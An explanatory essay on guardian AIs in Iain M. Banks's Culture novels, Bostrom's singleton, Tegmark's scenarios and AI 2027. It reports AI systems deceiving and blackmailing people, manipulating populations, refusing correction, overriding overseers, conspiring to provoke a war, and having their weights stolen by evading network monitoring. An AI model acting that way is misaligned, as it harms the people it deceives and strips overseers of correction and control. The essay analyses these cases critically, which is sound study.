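# Benevolent AI guardians that police rogue AI and dangerous technology in imagined futures

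## What is a guardian AI, and which imagined futures have one?

A guardian AI is an AI, or a group of AIs, with the power and the task of stopping catastrophic threats on behalf of others. Guardians appear in science fiction, in philosophical proposals, and in long scenarios in which some AI forecasters assign dates to future events. Most of these works start from the worry that technology which makes everyone rich also puts very destructive tools within reach of many people and machines, and that human police and armies may be too slow to deal with them. The works differ a good deal over what the guardian may do, whether people know it exists, and whether anyone can overrule it.

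*A few notes on The Culture* describes the civilisation in Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, where thirty trillion people live mostly in huge artificial habitats, lack for nothing material and have no laws. Suppose one of them builds a machine that copies itself out of whatever matter it finds, and each copy does the same. Unless something stops it, this Von Neumann machine (named after the mathematician) eventually turns everything into more of itself. Stopping it early matters a great deal. If the first machine weighs a kilogram and the total doubles every day, the copies weigh about a thousand tonnes after 20 days, about a billion tonnes after 40, and more than the Earth after 83.

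Banks's Culture has no police force, so noticing threats and acting on them falls to AIs, above all to the Minds, the superintelligent AIs that run its starships and large habitats. Banks allows that self-copying machines occasionally break out, probably by accident, but expects them not to last long against "beings possessed of a more rounded wit", who would rather adjust the machine's software and make friends with it. This optimistic view assumes that the AIs find out early, are stronger than the machine they find, and want to help.

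### Superintelligence, and AI that is misaligned, rogue or stolen

Most imagined guardians are superintelligences, meaning AIs much better than the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes AI "vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks". *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, an earlier paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, sets a similar standard. A superintelligence in his sense far outdoes even the most gifted people at almost everything, and he counts wisdom and social skills as well as scientific creativity. Wisdom matters for a guardian because a system that excelled at physics and hacking but lacked wisdom might be very good at catching a dangerous machine but unfit to decide which machines are dangerous.

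A misaligned AI has goals that differ from those its makers intended. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario about a fictional company named OpenBrain, gives a mild example. OpenBrain trains a model, Agent-3, to be honest and helpful. Agent-3 does not plot against anyone, but it ends up trying to do what looks good to OpenBrain, which is not always what is good.

A rogue AI acts against or outside the authority it is supposed to answer to. For example, an AI that runs a container port would be rogue if the harbour authority ordered it to hand back the controls and it locked the staff out instead.

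A stolen AI is one that someone has taken and used without any right to it. The theft may involve only a file, because a modern AI model is defined by a set of numbers called weights. In *AI 2027*, Chinese agents copy such a file out of an American data centre in under two hours.

One of these terms can apply without the others, though people often use them interchangeably. A stolen AI may work exactly as its makers designed it, but for the thief. Agent-3 is misaligned but still does its job under supervision. An AI with admirable goals goes rogue when it defies its overseers to do good. This complicates the whole subject, because a guardian that overrides the people it answers to in order to save them is also rogue by this definition.

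### Four jobs

Any guardian has to detect a threat, judge it, intervene, and be accountable for what it did. Stories tend to focus on the intervention because it is dramatic, but the other tasks are at least as hard.

A guardian can't find a self-copying machine in somebody's cellar unless it has some way of knowing what happens there. Competent opponents will also hide. The thieves in *AI 2027* send the weights out in small pieces and limit the transfer speed to avoid a noticeable jump in network traffic. Closer surveillance defeats more of these tricks but leaves everyone else with less privacy.

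Judgement is harder because the same evidence can fit both a harmless explanation and a terrible one. OpenBrain's researchers test Agent-3 at length and find its conduct reasonably consistent with the hope that it has absorbed its rules. But it could also be an AI that will behave differently once circumstances change, or one that is plotting and waiting. Most of the staff accept the comfortable explanation because they have no specific evidence for the others. A guardian faces the same difficulty with people, since a laboratory that grows a virus may be making a vaccine. The guardian can err by letting a disaster happen or by suppressing something innocent.

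Interventions range from very light measures to shutdown. The Culture gives a murderer a slap-drone, a machine that follows them for life to make sure they never kill again. *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control* (2026) recounts the gentler of *AI 2027*'s two endings, in which OpenBrain learns that its most capable model, Agent-4, is misaligned and switches it off. The choice depends partly on how sure the guardian is, because a light measure leaves room to correct a mistaken judgement, but it may be useless against something that doubles every day.

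A guardian is accountable for an intervention only if it must give its reasons to someone who can change what it does next. In Banks's Culture, anyone may propose a ballot on any issue, and every citizen, human or machine, has one vote. This check may be weaker than it sounds, because machines usually carry out the decisions, and Banks remarks that even the most arrogant starships "at least pretend to listen" when their passengers suggest a detour. A vote binds a guardian only if it would obey a result it disliked or the voters could make it obey.

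### Bostrom's singleton

A guardian able to defeat every possible challenger would be close to what Bostrom calls a singleton. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines the term as a world order in which a single agency makes the decisions at the highest level. This agency can prevent any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy, and can effectively control the major features of its domain, including taxes and the division of territory.

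Bostrom's definition of a singleton leaves open who or what the agency is. It could be a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship or a friendly superintelligent machine. Bostrom also counts a moral code, provided that it spreads everywhere and enforces itself. If the code requires its followers to favour one another, and they can monitor compliance well enough, outsiders have a selfish reason to join, until nobody is left outside. A singleton could also contain many different independent agents with their own goals, as a liberal state does, and its inhabitants or their elected representatives could decide what it does.

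A guardian is therefore different from a singleton. A dictator who rules the world for his own benefit heads a singleton but is not a guardian. The Culture has guardians but is not a singleton. By Bostrom's test, even a world government is not a singleton if alien civilisations are within reach, and Banks's galaxy contains a few dozen major spacefaring civilisations.

Bostrom argues that a good singleton could solve coordination problems that a world of many independent powers may fail to solve. His examples include arms races with weapons that could cause extinction, and a race to colonise space that burns up its resources. He also fears that one state, group or person might gain a decisive technology and use it against everyone else, and that evolutionary pressure might push a population toward a dreadful outcome. Guardian AIs in fiction prevent the same kinds of arms races and technological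 takeovers.

Bostrom's argument against a singleton is that it concentrates all the risk in one place. When one state among many turns bad, rivals may overtake or invade it, its people may leave, and better-run neighbours give reformers ideas and an example. None of this can rescue people inside a bad singleton, because it has no rivals or neighbours. Bostrom suggests that a good singleton might reduce the danger by maintaining a variety of societies within itself, but this safeguard seems weak because it lasts only as long as the singleton stays good. He adds that improved surveillance and mind control could make a singleton permanent.

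Bostrom says it is an open question whether one will form, but he thinks it more likely than not that life originating on Earth will eventually form one. He points to the growth of human organisation from hunter-gatherer bands to nation states and international bodies, and to technologies that could help, such as reliable lie detection. He also notes that wider use of cryptography could work against some kinds. The historical trend is real but only weak evidence for a claim about the far future.

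### Guardians that rule, guardians that only prevent, and guardians that hide

The physicist Max Tegmark's book *Life 3.0* (2017) contains twelve scenarios for life after advanced AI, which Conn (2017), in *AI Aftermath Scenarios*, summarises. Three of them have guardians, and they make a useful contrast:

- The benevolent dictator rules. Everybody knows that the AI runs society and enforces strict rules, and most people approve.
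- The gatekeeper only prevents. It interferes as little as it must to stop anyone from creating a second superintelligence.
- The protector god hides. It is close to all-knowing and all-powerful, and it works for human happiness while leaving people with the feeling that they control their own destiny. Many doubt that it exists.

How much a guardian AI does is separate from how visible it is, so a hidden guardian can still be ambitious. The protector god is invisible but very ambitious, since it aims to make people happy and not only safe. Bostrom describes a machine singleton that is also "virtually undetectable" in daily life. Its role is limited to prevention, because it enforces only certain background conditions, such as security.

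A guardian with a narrow task can still have a large effect. The gatekeeper forbids only one thing, yet in Conn's summary technological progress stops forever under it, although helpful robots of slightly less than human intelligence are everywhere. Presumably too many lines of research lead towards the forbidden machine. Hiding also makes the fourth job harder, because people can't demand an explanation from a guardian that is only rumoured to exist, whereas they can at least petition a dictator.

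In some imagined futures, humans do the guarding instead of an AI. Another of Tegmark's scenarios, named after Orwell's *1984*, has a human surveillance state that bans certain kinds of AI research. A friendlier version is *AI 2040* by the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, which Axios' *First look* (2026) covered on 9 July 2026. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the United States and China in this scenario make a verified deal to ban runaway intelligence explosions, which are bursts of AI progress that outrun human control. Superintelligence then arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. The AI Nanny, proposed by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, falls between these human arrangements and permanent rule by a machine. It is a guardian AI that would hold off superintelligence until people understood it better.

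| Work | Date | Guardians | Does the public know? | What they forbid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banks's Culture novels | 1987–2012 | Many Minds | Mostly | Killing, conquest, runaway machines |
| Bostrom's hidden singleton | 2005 | One AI | Hardly | Threats to security |
| Goertzel's AI Nanny | 2012 | One AI | Yes | Premature superintelligence |
| Tegmark's benevolent dictator | 2017 | One AI | Yes | Breaches of its strict rules |
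| Tegmark's gatekeeper | 2017 | One AI | Not specified | A second superintelligence |
| Tegmark's protector god | 2017 | One AI | Many doubt it | Nothing openly |
| *AI 2027*, gentler ending | 2025 | A company, with AI monitors | Partly | Misaligned AI |
| *AI 2040: Plan A* | 2026 | Two governments | Yes | Runaway intelligence explosions |

Banks is the only one here to imagine a whole society of AI guardians, while the two newest works leave the decisive action to people. Eight works are too few to establish a trend, but the obvious reason for the difference is that the newer scenarios begin in the present, before anyone has a superintelligence to trust.

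A future with a benevolent AI guardian also depends on several uncertain steps. In *Plan B for Strong AI*, the historian Michael Bess (2020) asks whether people can build a superintelligent machine, whether they will, whether a global hegemon then emerges, and whether it is malevolent or benevolent. (He argues that humankind should refrain from building such a machine.) Suppose, for illustration, that each of the four steps has a 70 per cent chance of leading towards a guardian, given the steps before it. The chance of all four is then 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 24 per cent. Yet readers tend to find a story more likely when it has more detail. *Burdensome Details* describes an experiment in which people thought it more probable that President Reagan would support unwed mothers and also cut support to local governments than that he would support unwed mothers, although two events together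 cannot be more probable than either one alone.

### What stories can and cannot show

Novels and scenarios are best read as thought experiments. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) groups speculative fiction with Galileo's falling bodies and Searle's Chinese Room, imagined cases that clarify a question without settling it by observation. Writing a story forces an author to work out details that a slogan omits, which exposes hidden assumptions. For instance, Banks is calm about self-copying machines partly because he believes any real AI would find the project boring, and the Culture could fail if he is wrong. Stories also reveal conflicts between aims, such as the safety a gatekeeper provides and the progress it ends. They cannot supply probabilities. *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* points out that a storyteller has to follow a single line through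 the future and can never write "I don't know" where the plot needs an event. Nobody can yet check the imagined outcomes, either. *The Science Fiction Science Method* (Rahwan, Shariff and Bonnefon, 2025) proposes putting volunteers into simulated futures and measuring what they do, but concedes that even these experiments have no real world to generalise to, because the simulated world may never exist. Forecasters' scenarios rest on more research than most novels do, but they share this limitation. Kokotajlo and colleagues call much of *AI 2027* guesswork, and they wrote its gentler ending because they also wanted to depict a more hopeful outcome, so its inclusion is no reason to think it likely. The AI Futures Project offers *AI 2040* as "a recommendation, not a prediction".

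## How do the Minds and Special Circumstances protect the Culture?

In Banks's 1994 essay *A Few Notes on the Culture*, the machines keep order so gently that most citizens would hardly notice. But his novels dwell on cases where gentleness isn't enough, and the Culture lies, blackmails, and on one occasion sets off a war that kills billions.

### Minds, Contact and Special Circumstances

A Mind is to its starship roughly what a brain is to a body. The rest of the ship is life support and transport, and the people aboard have no part in flying it. Banks describes their status as "somewhere between passengers, pets and parasites". Most citizens, though, live on Orbitals, ring-shaped habitats about three million kilometres across. The Hub at the centre of the ring houses a controlling AI, often a Mind, that runs the factories, transport and communications for billions of people.

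A Hub is therefore well placed to notice trouble. *The Ambiguous Utopia of Iain M. Banks*, a New Atlantis essay on the novels, notes that everyone carries a terminal for asking the Mind questions and ordering things from it, and that the Mind monitors every inhabitant. People can tell it to stop listening to their conversations, and it seems to comply, at least for a while, though it is unclear how they would check.

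No single Mind commands the rest. Banks traces this to life in space. An army can surround a rebellious town on a planet, but a ship or habitat that supplies its own needs is much harder to hold, and a ruler who attacks it may destroy what he wanted to control. The Culture began as an alliance of such ships and habitats, which wanted independence from states and companies, and it never acquired a capital. Each of Contact's largest ships, the General Systems Vehicles, holds everything the Culture knows and can do anything the Culture can do, so the civilisation could start again from any one that survived an attack.

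Anyone with a reasonable claim to be affected by a local question can vote on it, and humans take turns as liaison officers to the machines that carry out the result. One of the few rules the Culture follows exactly is that the more people want power, the less access to it they should have. Votes can also settle very large questions, such as whether to go to war with the Idirans, a fanatically religious and expansionist species. The ships and habitats voted separately on that war, and the minority declared itself neutral. Part of it never rejoined. Leaving in one's own ship is a stronger protection than a vote, but a human who leaves this way still depends on the Mind that runs the ship.

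Contact finds, studies and evaluates other civilisations, and deals with them where it thinks this wise. Banks says it is no more typical of the Culture than an armed service is of a peaceful state. Its covert branch, Special Circumstances, is less typical still. The first Culture novel, *Consider Phlebas* (1987), describes the branch as a "moral espionage weapon" with an air of secrecy in a society that almost worships openness (quoted in Boucher and McAvan, 2026, *The Digital Tech Broligarchy's Interest in Left-Wing Science Fiction*).

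Special Circumstances agents don't claim to be innocent. The New Atlantis quotes a conversation from *Use of Weapons* (1990) in which the agent Diziet Sma tells a recruit, Zakalwe, that the organisation works in the moral equivalent of black holes, where the ordinary rules of right and wrong break down. When he replies that some people would call this an excuse for bad behaviour, she concedes that it may be one.

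### Slap-drones, games and supervised exile

Inside the Culture, most enforcement relies on manners. People who behave badly stop getting invited to parties, and they may find sarcastic anonymous articles about themselves on the information network. Theft is rare because anyone can get a replacement for an object, so objects have only sentimental value.

The Culture responds more strongly to murder, which Banks defines as irretrievable brain death or, for an AI, the total loss of its personality. It offers the murderer treatment and assigns a lifelong slap-drone. The drone only has to stay close and act quickly; it doesn't have to predict crimes or understand the person it follows. *The Machine Minds in Iain M. Banks's Culture Series* (Fetlińska, 2018) describes a drone in *Excession* (1996) that checks all its own systems, scans its surroundings and reflects on its situation in under two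 seconds. If slap-drones are comparably fast, they have plenty of time to stop a punch.

The drone also publicly marks the murderer. In *The Player of Games* (1988), the hero, Gurgeh, explains to a foreigner that its presence reminds everyone of the crime, so the murderer doesn't "get invited to too many parties", which amounts to social death. The drone can't protect the first victim, because it arrives only after somebody has died. Gurgeh answers that few people have a motive to kill, and that the terminals make it difficult to get away with anything.

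The Culture provides games for would-be tyrants. Banks imagines entire Orbitals devoted to elaborate contests for megalomaniacs, although most of the play takes place in virtual reality. At the deepest setting, players can forget that an outside world exists and need real effort to come back. Someone who wants to rule millions can experience doing so without hurting anyone, but this doesn't work for people who insist that their subjects be real.

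Such a person might get hold of a starship with no AI in control and set off to become god or emperor of some backward planet. The Culture lets the ship leave, but Contact follows it and does whatever it thinks appropriate to prevent harm to the people there. Banks remarks that this "tends to be frustrating", and that most megalomaniacs find the games more satisfying.

Others renounce the Culture altogether and move to a civilisation with the kind of ranks and rewards they want. They lose access to Culture technology when they go. This rule matters because one person with the Culture's tools could presumably conquer a society that had only muskets. Contact also supervises their arrival, so that they don't start with too great an advantage over the locals, and keeps the option of interfering later. Contact and Special Circumstances recruit a few of these misfits. AIs with similar personality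 problems have similar choices.

All these measures leave the offender alive and mostly free. They also share a weakness, since each depends on a machine so much faster and better informed than the offender that it can safely wait. Few human police forces could safely let an armed man board a ship and then see what he did.

Some readers doubt that the machines are as relaxed as they look. *the culture novels as a dystopia*, an essay posted online, calls the Culture's humans a manipulated population and finds them strangely alike. Even Gurgeh, whom the novel treats as an oddity, shares nearly all of his society's values. The same essay argues that most of the novels take the point of view of the Culture's members and so accept its ideology. The New Atlantis points to Marain, a language that the Minds invented to shape how its speakers think. A drone notices Gurgeh's personality change when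 he mostly speaks a foreign language.

In a 2010 email interview for a doctorate on the Culture, Banks said that Marain contains "encouragements to think clearly and rationally" (Roberts, 2014). This somewhat understates how far the language is engineered to shape a population's habits of thought. It suggests that slap-drones are rare partly because the Minds prevent much misbehaviour before it happens.

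### How Special Circumstances brought down the Empire of Azad

*The Player of Games* follows one covert operation from start to finish. The Empire of Azad is a cruel, stratified state in the Small Magellanic Cloud that fills its high offices through a game, also called Azad. About 12,000 players enter the main series, and the winner becomes emperor. The game is so intricate that the way people play reveals their politics and philosophy. The empire's subjects generally believe the contest is fair, which helps to justify the hierarchy. In practice, the game reproduces the ruling group's preferences about sex and caste.

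Special Circumstances planned to bring down the empire without a war by attacking the belief that held it together. It needed an outsider who could beat the Azadians at their own game, so it chose Gurgeh, a famous player bored with his successful life.

Special Circumstances first asks Gurgeh to make a long journey, and won't explain why. While he hesitates, Mawhrin-Skel, a drone supposedly thrown out of Special Circumstances for its unstable personality, persuades him to cheat in a match for a perfect win. The drone records him cheating and threatens to expose him unless he accepts the mission and makes its reinstatement a condition. Gurgeh gives in and spends the two-year voyage learning the game.

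Gurgeh arrives with another drone, Flere-Imsaho, as his escort. His opponents form secret alliances against him, which the rules allow, but he keeps winning, and he eventually finds himself playing as the Culture would, with authority spread across the board instead of concentrated at the top. He faces the emperor in the final on a planet where a wall of fire periodically sweeps across the land. According to TV Tropes, a website where fans analyse stories, Flere-Imsaho's task, unknown to Gurgeh, is to tell the emperor that Gurgeh represents the Culture and that the Culture will invade if Gurgeh wins.

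Facing defeat, the emperor has his men wreck the castle's fire defences and light a second fire closer in, then tries to kill Gurgeh. Flere-Imsaho deflects the shot, which kills the emperor, and refuses to tell Gurgeh whether this was an accident. The empire collapses without further action by the Culture. The closing sentences reveal that Flere-Imsaho, the machine that served as Gurgeh's bodyguard, had also played the part of Mawhrin-Skel, his blackmailer.

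To protect the Culture, the operation used only one man and a drone, whereas the Idiran War destroyed 53 planets and half a dozen stars, by the count in The New Atlantis. But Special Circumstances deceived Gurgeh, one of the Culture's own citizens, and exposed him to a serious risk of death. Horová (2022), in *The State at Play*, reads Banks's game novels as a critique of both empire and civilisation in their contested relationship with the individual, and Gurgeh's treatment fits that reading well. Nobody consulted the empire's subjects, either. Boucher and McAvan describe the empire as dissolving into chaos, and any account of the operation's benefits should subtract whatever harm that chaos caused.

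Readers disagree about what such interference is for. Banks writes that Contact prefers to help other civilisations develop their own potential and does not want to turn them into miniature Cultures. Boucher and McAvan see it as a form of imperialism that holds back any species whose values the Minds dislike. The New Atlantis compares it to the foreign policy of George W. Bush, whom Banks detested. The novel gives some support to each side, since the Azadians get rid of a savage government, but the Minds decide which governments count as savage.

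### Banks's statistical defence, and the war on Chel

Banks invented the Culture to solve this problem. He told Roberts that he had a character, Zakalwe, who was a supreme warrior, and that he wanted him to fight for the good side. He therefore gave Zakalwe an employer whose dirty work was justified. The justification always rested on statistics, because the Culture had to show, and not just claim, that its uninvited meddling usually did good.

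He doesn't spell out the method, but the Minds would presumably compare societies in which Contact had interfered with similar societies it had left alone, and see which group suffered less. A single case proves very little, since nobody can observe what Azad would have become if Gurgeh had stayed at home. Across many cases, differences in luck should tend to cancel out.

In *Look to Windward* (2000), a well-meant intervention by the Culture goes badly wrong. The Chelgrians, a species descended from fierce predators, live under a rigid caste system. The Culture secretly builds up a movement for equality among them, which leads to a civil war. Publishers Weekly's review of the novel puts the death toll at five billion, while Johnson, in a podcast on classic science fiction, gives four and a half billion in only about 50 days. Either figure is more than half of Earth's current population.

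The revenge plot helps to check the number of war dead. Some Chelgrians who have left the physical universe now run the Chelgrian heaven, and they refuse to admit the war dead until an equal number of Culture deaths avenges them. So a Chelgrian officer named Quilan travels to Masaq' Orbital to destroy its Hub Mind. The Orbital has about 50 billion inhabitants, according to Kirkus Reviews' *Look to Windward*, and Wrong Questions' *Look to Windward by Iain M. Banks* (2013) says that the resulting chaos would kill about ten per cent of them. That is about five billion people, close to both estimates of the war dead.

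Losses on this scale make the statistical defence much harder to support. Suppose, for illustration, that a successful intervention saves ten million lives on average. One disaster like Chel then cancels out 500 successes. To save more lives than it loses, the Culture has to keep such disasters below about one in 500 interventions, and a modest number of good results can't show that it has. If the true rate were exactly one in 500, there would still be about a 37 per cent chance of 500 interventions passing without a disaster. It would take about 1,500 interventions for that chance to fall to 5 per cent. The Culture may have enough cases, since it is nine thousand years old and Banks's galaxy has tens of thousands of species that might develop space travel. But the cases would also have to be similar, and a caste society of former predators may not resemble the societies where intervention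 went well.

Roberts asked Banks whether Chel meant that the statistical approach was fundamentally flawed. Banks thought it proved only that "you'll never get it right every time", even with good statistics and the best intentions. He said the Culture admits what it did and adds the lesson to its statistics, which makes later interventions more cautious and more likely to work. He also said the disaster was nearly unique and left the Culture horrified and guilty.

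This is a reasonable defence of a policy, and more than most empires have offered. It does little for the Chelgrians, who suffer for a lesson that benefits somebody else. It also leaves the Minds to collect the data, choose the comparisons and judge their own results. Sma is more modest than Banks when she talks to Zakalwe about Special Circumstances in *Use of Weapons*: "we even think we can prove it, but we can never be sure".

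The New Atlantis suggests that the Minds failed to see the war coming either because Banks was careless or because the Minds are much better at controlling people than at understanding them. They can predict people who speak their language and use their drugs, but they have trouble with everyone else. On this reading, thousands of peaceful years on the Orbitals are poor evidence that the Minds can safely manage a foreign society. A Strange Horizons review of the novel draws a similar conclusion, that good intentions can't guarantee good results even when backed by enormous intelligence.

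The Culture handles the attack on Masaq' far better than it handled Chel. Quilan carries a device that holds the personality of a long-dead Chelgrian admiral, his supposed ally, who is actually a Culture spy. The Hub Mind therefore knows about the plot, and the massacre never takes place, although the Mind can't trace the source of Quilan's weapon and suspects that some warlike Culture Minds may have supplied it. The Mind still chooses to die because it is troubled by its memories of running a warship in the Idiran War. It arranges for a successor to look after the Orbital and destroys its own higher functions, and the grieving Quilan accepts its offer to die with it.

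The Culture then takes revenge by sending an artificial assassin after the Chelgrian priest behind the plot and his closest associates. The machine turns into a swarm of insects that eat the priest from the inside. The New Atlantis finds no reason for the cruelty of this killing at the end of the book, and observes that nobody is there to be frightened by it. The plot had already failed, so the cruelty protected no one on Masaq', and it could have discouraged later attackers only if they heard about it. The scene is hard to reconcile with the guilt Banks describes, and he may have meant it to be.

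### Why the Minds stay benevolent

A Mind could presumably do far worse to its own citizens if it wanted to, and nobody aboard could stop it. Banks explains why this almost never happens, starting with how the AIs are designed. Other AIs have built the Culture's AIs for nearly all of its history, within very broad but real limits. He says they design each new AI to want to live, experience and understand, and to find its own existence rewarding.

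Banks's calm about self-copying machines rests on an argument about boredom. He argues that interest comes from the unknown, so any self-respecting AI would hate a universe that was fully understood and everywhere the same. Such an AI has a reason to preserve variety, and other people are a large part of that variety. The Culture's humans need Contact's good works to feel useful. In the AIs, Banks writes, an equally strong desire to experience largely replaces that need.

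In *Look to Windward*, the Culture's machines reflect the character of the civilisation that first made them. Fetlińska quotes the novel's short history of AI, according to which people who build a mind greater than their own would be unwise to build one that loathes them. Other civilisations tried to make "perfect" AIs, without their makers' values or morality, and these almost always left the physical universe at once. Fetlińska argues that emotion ties the Culture's machines to its people. Her best example is the short story "Descendant", in which an intelligent spacesuit carries its owner's corpse for 34 days, although it would travel faster alone, and explains this as sentiment.

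This works only if someone knows how to give a mind these desires, the desires survive thousands of years of AIs designing other AIs, and interest leads to care. An entomologist may be fascinated by beetles and still pin them to a board. Fetlińska's other examples show that the connection between interest and care is weak even in Banks's fiction. One drone can't stand humans, whom it thinks of as slow lumps, and the Minds spend their leisure in simulated universes that they enjoy more than the real one.

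The "perfect" AIs also depend on convenient physics. In Banks's universe, a machine that cares nothing for its makers can go somewhere else, and does. If it couldn't leave, it might compete with them for energy and matter.

Banks acknowledged that he could support little of this. In the essay, he concedes that real AIs might refuse to have anything to do with humans, and he calls their cooperation only "quite possible". He told Roberts that AI was probably inevitable, barring catastrophes, but that arguments about its nature were premature and of limited use. He describes the kind of mind one would want as a guardian but gives no method for building one, and he never claimed to.

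### What AI leaders take from the novels

Several of the people now trying to build such machines admire Banks. The Economist's *To understand the tech lords, look to their libraries* reports that DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, named a meeting room after him, and that *The Player of Games* was one of only two novels in Mark Zuckerberg's 2015 book club. In 2018 Jeff Bezos announced plans to film the series. Boucher and McAvan quote Demis Hassabis, who runs DeepMind, calling the Culture "the best picture of a post-AGI future", meaning one in which machines have matched human abilities in general.

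Elon Musk has borrowed the most from Banks. He named SpaceX's rocket-recovery vessels after Banks's ships, and Boucher and McAvan report that his family office is called Excession. In 2018 he described himself as "a utopian anarchist of the kind best described by Iain Banks". In *Elon Musk Just Doesn't Understand the Sci-Fi Visions of Iain M. Banks*, Carroll finds that claim hard to take seriously. Language Log's *The future of AI* (2024) records Musk telling a technology conference that AI would probably bring Banks's "space socialism". Some of these readers might have surprised Banks, who summed up the Culture as "hippy commies with hyper-weapons" and told Roberts that he pretty much despised American libertarianism.

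Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, makes the most substantial use of the books. His 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* describes how well things could go if people manage the risks of powerful AI, which he sees as the only obstacle to a fundamentally positive future. He closes with the Culture, using *The Player of Games* to illustrate his principles. *GSV Hopelessly Optimistic But Still Right* (2024), a post on the discussion site MetaFilter, quotes his conclusion that the Culture's values are "a winning strategy". His reason is that they are the sum of a million small decisions with clear moral force, which tend to pull everyone onto the same side. Boucher and McAvan attribute a different reason to him, that the Culture uses AI to cut short competition and violence. The quoted words emphasise fairness and cooperation, which anyone can practise.

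The novel only partly supports him. Gurgeh does win by playing as the Culture, and his victory discredits the empire. But cooperative values won the game with a good deal of help from Special Circumstances. A machine blackmailed Gurgeh into playing, and the same machine saved his life by deflecting a shot. If TV Tropes has the plot right, the emperor also believed that losing meant invasion.

The Continuations blog post *machina deus* criticizes Amodei's essay more harshly. It claims that a longing to submit to gods lies beneath the essay's numbers and footnotes, and cites the closing paragraphs on the Culture as evidence. That seems unfair to Amodei, who spends much of his time on what could go wrong with AI, though humans in the Culture have indeed handed nearly all practical power to machines.

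Boucher and McAvan are more worried about Special Circumstances. They compare it to the German jurist Carl Schmitt's "state of exception", in which a ruler suspends the normal rules to meet an emergency. They argue that the novels are ironic and ambivalent about this, but that technology leaders who miss the irony can read them as permission to do harm now, and to accept lost jobs and weaker democracy, for the sake of abundance later. The argument explains why the books might appeal to powerful people, but there is little evidence that the books have influenced any decision. Naming a ship or a meeting room after a novel shows affection for it, and an executive who wanted to take such risks could easily find other reasons.

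## What does the Culture do about stolen, treacherous and faulty AIs?

In his essay, Banks explains that the Culture's way of making AIs leaves a small number with personality problems. Each of these machines can choose to cooperate in a redesign, accept a more limited role than it might otherwise have had, or go into exile under constraints like those on humans who leave.

Some AIs turn out faulty because the Culture sets only broad limits when it designs a mind. Each AI becomes an individual, including a few that nobody would trust with a weapon. In a society this large, even a tiny failure rate produces many faulty AIs. If the Culture had one drone for every thousand of its thirty trillion people, and one drone in a million went wrong, it would have 30,000 faulty drones.

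AI researchers call a system corrigible if it lets its authorised overseers correct it, retrain it or shut it down. By that standard the Culture's AIs are only partly corrigible, because a faulty machine can refuse the redesign if it gives up some freedom. The Culture treats its murderers in much the same way, with an offer of treatment and a slap-drone. The arrangement is humane, but it works only if somebody notices the fault and somebody stronger can enforce the terms. A drone could hide its fault, and a Mind with a warship might ignore the offer.

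### Mawhrin-Skel

Mawhrin-Skel, the drone that blackmails Gurgeh in *The Player of Games*, looks like an AI living under this rule. Special Circumstances has supposedly dismissed it and removed its weapons, and it now lives among civilians.

Taken at face value, the blackmail shows that restricting the drone to a limited role failed. Disarming it didn't remove its resentment, and it could still record a conversation and work out what would shame a famous man. Manners couldn't restrain it either, because it didn't mind losing friends.

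But Mawhrin-Skel was Flere-Imsaho in disguise, working for Special Circumstances all along. The novel therefore can't show whether a limited role works on a truly faulty drone, since it may not contain one. The disguise was a good one because people in the Culture know that such drones exist and that nobody locks them up, so Gurgeh had little reason to doubt this one. He never learns the whole truth.

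A citizen of the Culture ought to find this worrying, because a drone that has really broken with its makers can behave exactly like one following their secret orders. Banks uses the trick again in *Excession* (1996), with a much larger machine.

### The hunt for a stranded Mind

*Consider Phlebas* takes place four years into the war with the Idirans. Reactor's *The Culture Reread* (2018) recounts how a factory ship ejects a newly built Mind in a makeshift vessel shortly before the ship is destroyed. A hostile fleet corners the Mind, which escapes by a trick of four-dimensional travel and hides on Schar's World, a dead planet. Godlike beings called the Dra'Azon keep the planet as a monument to its extinct inhabitants, and their barrier damages or destroys almost anything that tries to land. The Idirans send Horza, a shape-changing spy who once worked there as a caretaker, because they hope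 the Dra'Azon will let him through.

Capturing a Mind would have let the Idirans closely examine the most important part of a Culture starship. They might also have learned how it had escaped them and what it knew about the Culture's plans. But the Mind might not have worked for them, because it had loyalties of its own and could have refused. The Idirans would have had a prisoner to question or take apart, whereas a thief who copies the weights of a present-day AI model gets a program that runs for him much as it ran for its owner.

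The Culture gets the Mind back, but more by luck than by planning. Two Idiran soldiers reach the planet before Horza and kill the members of his species, the Changers, who are stationed there. The soldiers don't know that the Changers are their allies, so they treat Horza's party as enemies too. The two groups that came to seize the Mind largely destroy each other in the underground railway where it is hiding. Perosteck Balveda, a Special Circumstances agent whom Horza brought as a prisoner, kills the last Idiran. The recovered Mind becomes a starship and takes Horza's name.

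Hardly any of this depended on superior intelligence. The barrier belonged to somebody else, one part of the enemy didn't know what another was doing, and the last defender was a captive human.

When the Culture can't defend something, destroying it is a more reliable way to keep it from the enemy. In the same novel, the Culture evacuates and destroys an Orbital called Vavatch so that the Idirans can't have it. This is a large loss but morally fairly simple, because the inhabitants can leave first. But a Mind is itself a citizen, so destroying one for the same reason would mean killing the person the Culture was trying to save.

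An enemy can also take over an AI without carrying it off. Early in *Excession*, an alien object takes control of a ship that was investigating it. The ship belongs to the Zetetic Elench, a civilisation about as advanced as the Culture. One of its drones copies its mind into a twin, as the ship had planned in advance, and tries to escape. Fetlińska quotes the passage in which the drone tells itself to stay calm although the ship that built it, and probably knows it better than it knows itself, is being "corrupted, seduced, taken over". This plan may be the most practical precaution against theft in these novels, because it allows for the possibility that the strongest machine present has already been taken over and leaves a weaker one to carry on.

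### How some of the Minds arranged a war

The object that captured the Elench ship is the Excession, a perfect black sphere that appears at the edge of Culture space and seems to be older than the universe. An informal group of senior Minds called the Interesting Times Gang, loosely connected with Special Circumstances, tries to manage the Culture's response. Some members of the group also want to use the emergency to start a war.

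Their target is the Affront, a fast-expanding species. Others gave it that name to criticize its cruelty, but it took the name as a compliment. In an especially vile example from TV Tropes' *Excession*, one of the first things the Affront did when they learned to manipulate genes was to alter their own females so that sex would bring only pain and fear. But the Affront want friendly relations with the Culture and don't seem to be planning an attack on it. If the Culture moved against them, even to help their victims, it would look like the aggressor. The conspirators therefore set out to make the Affront strike first.

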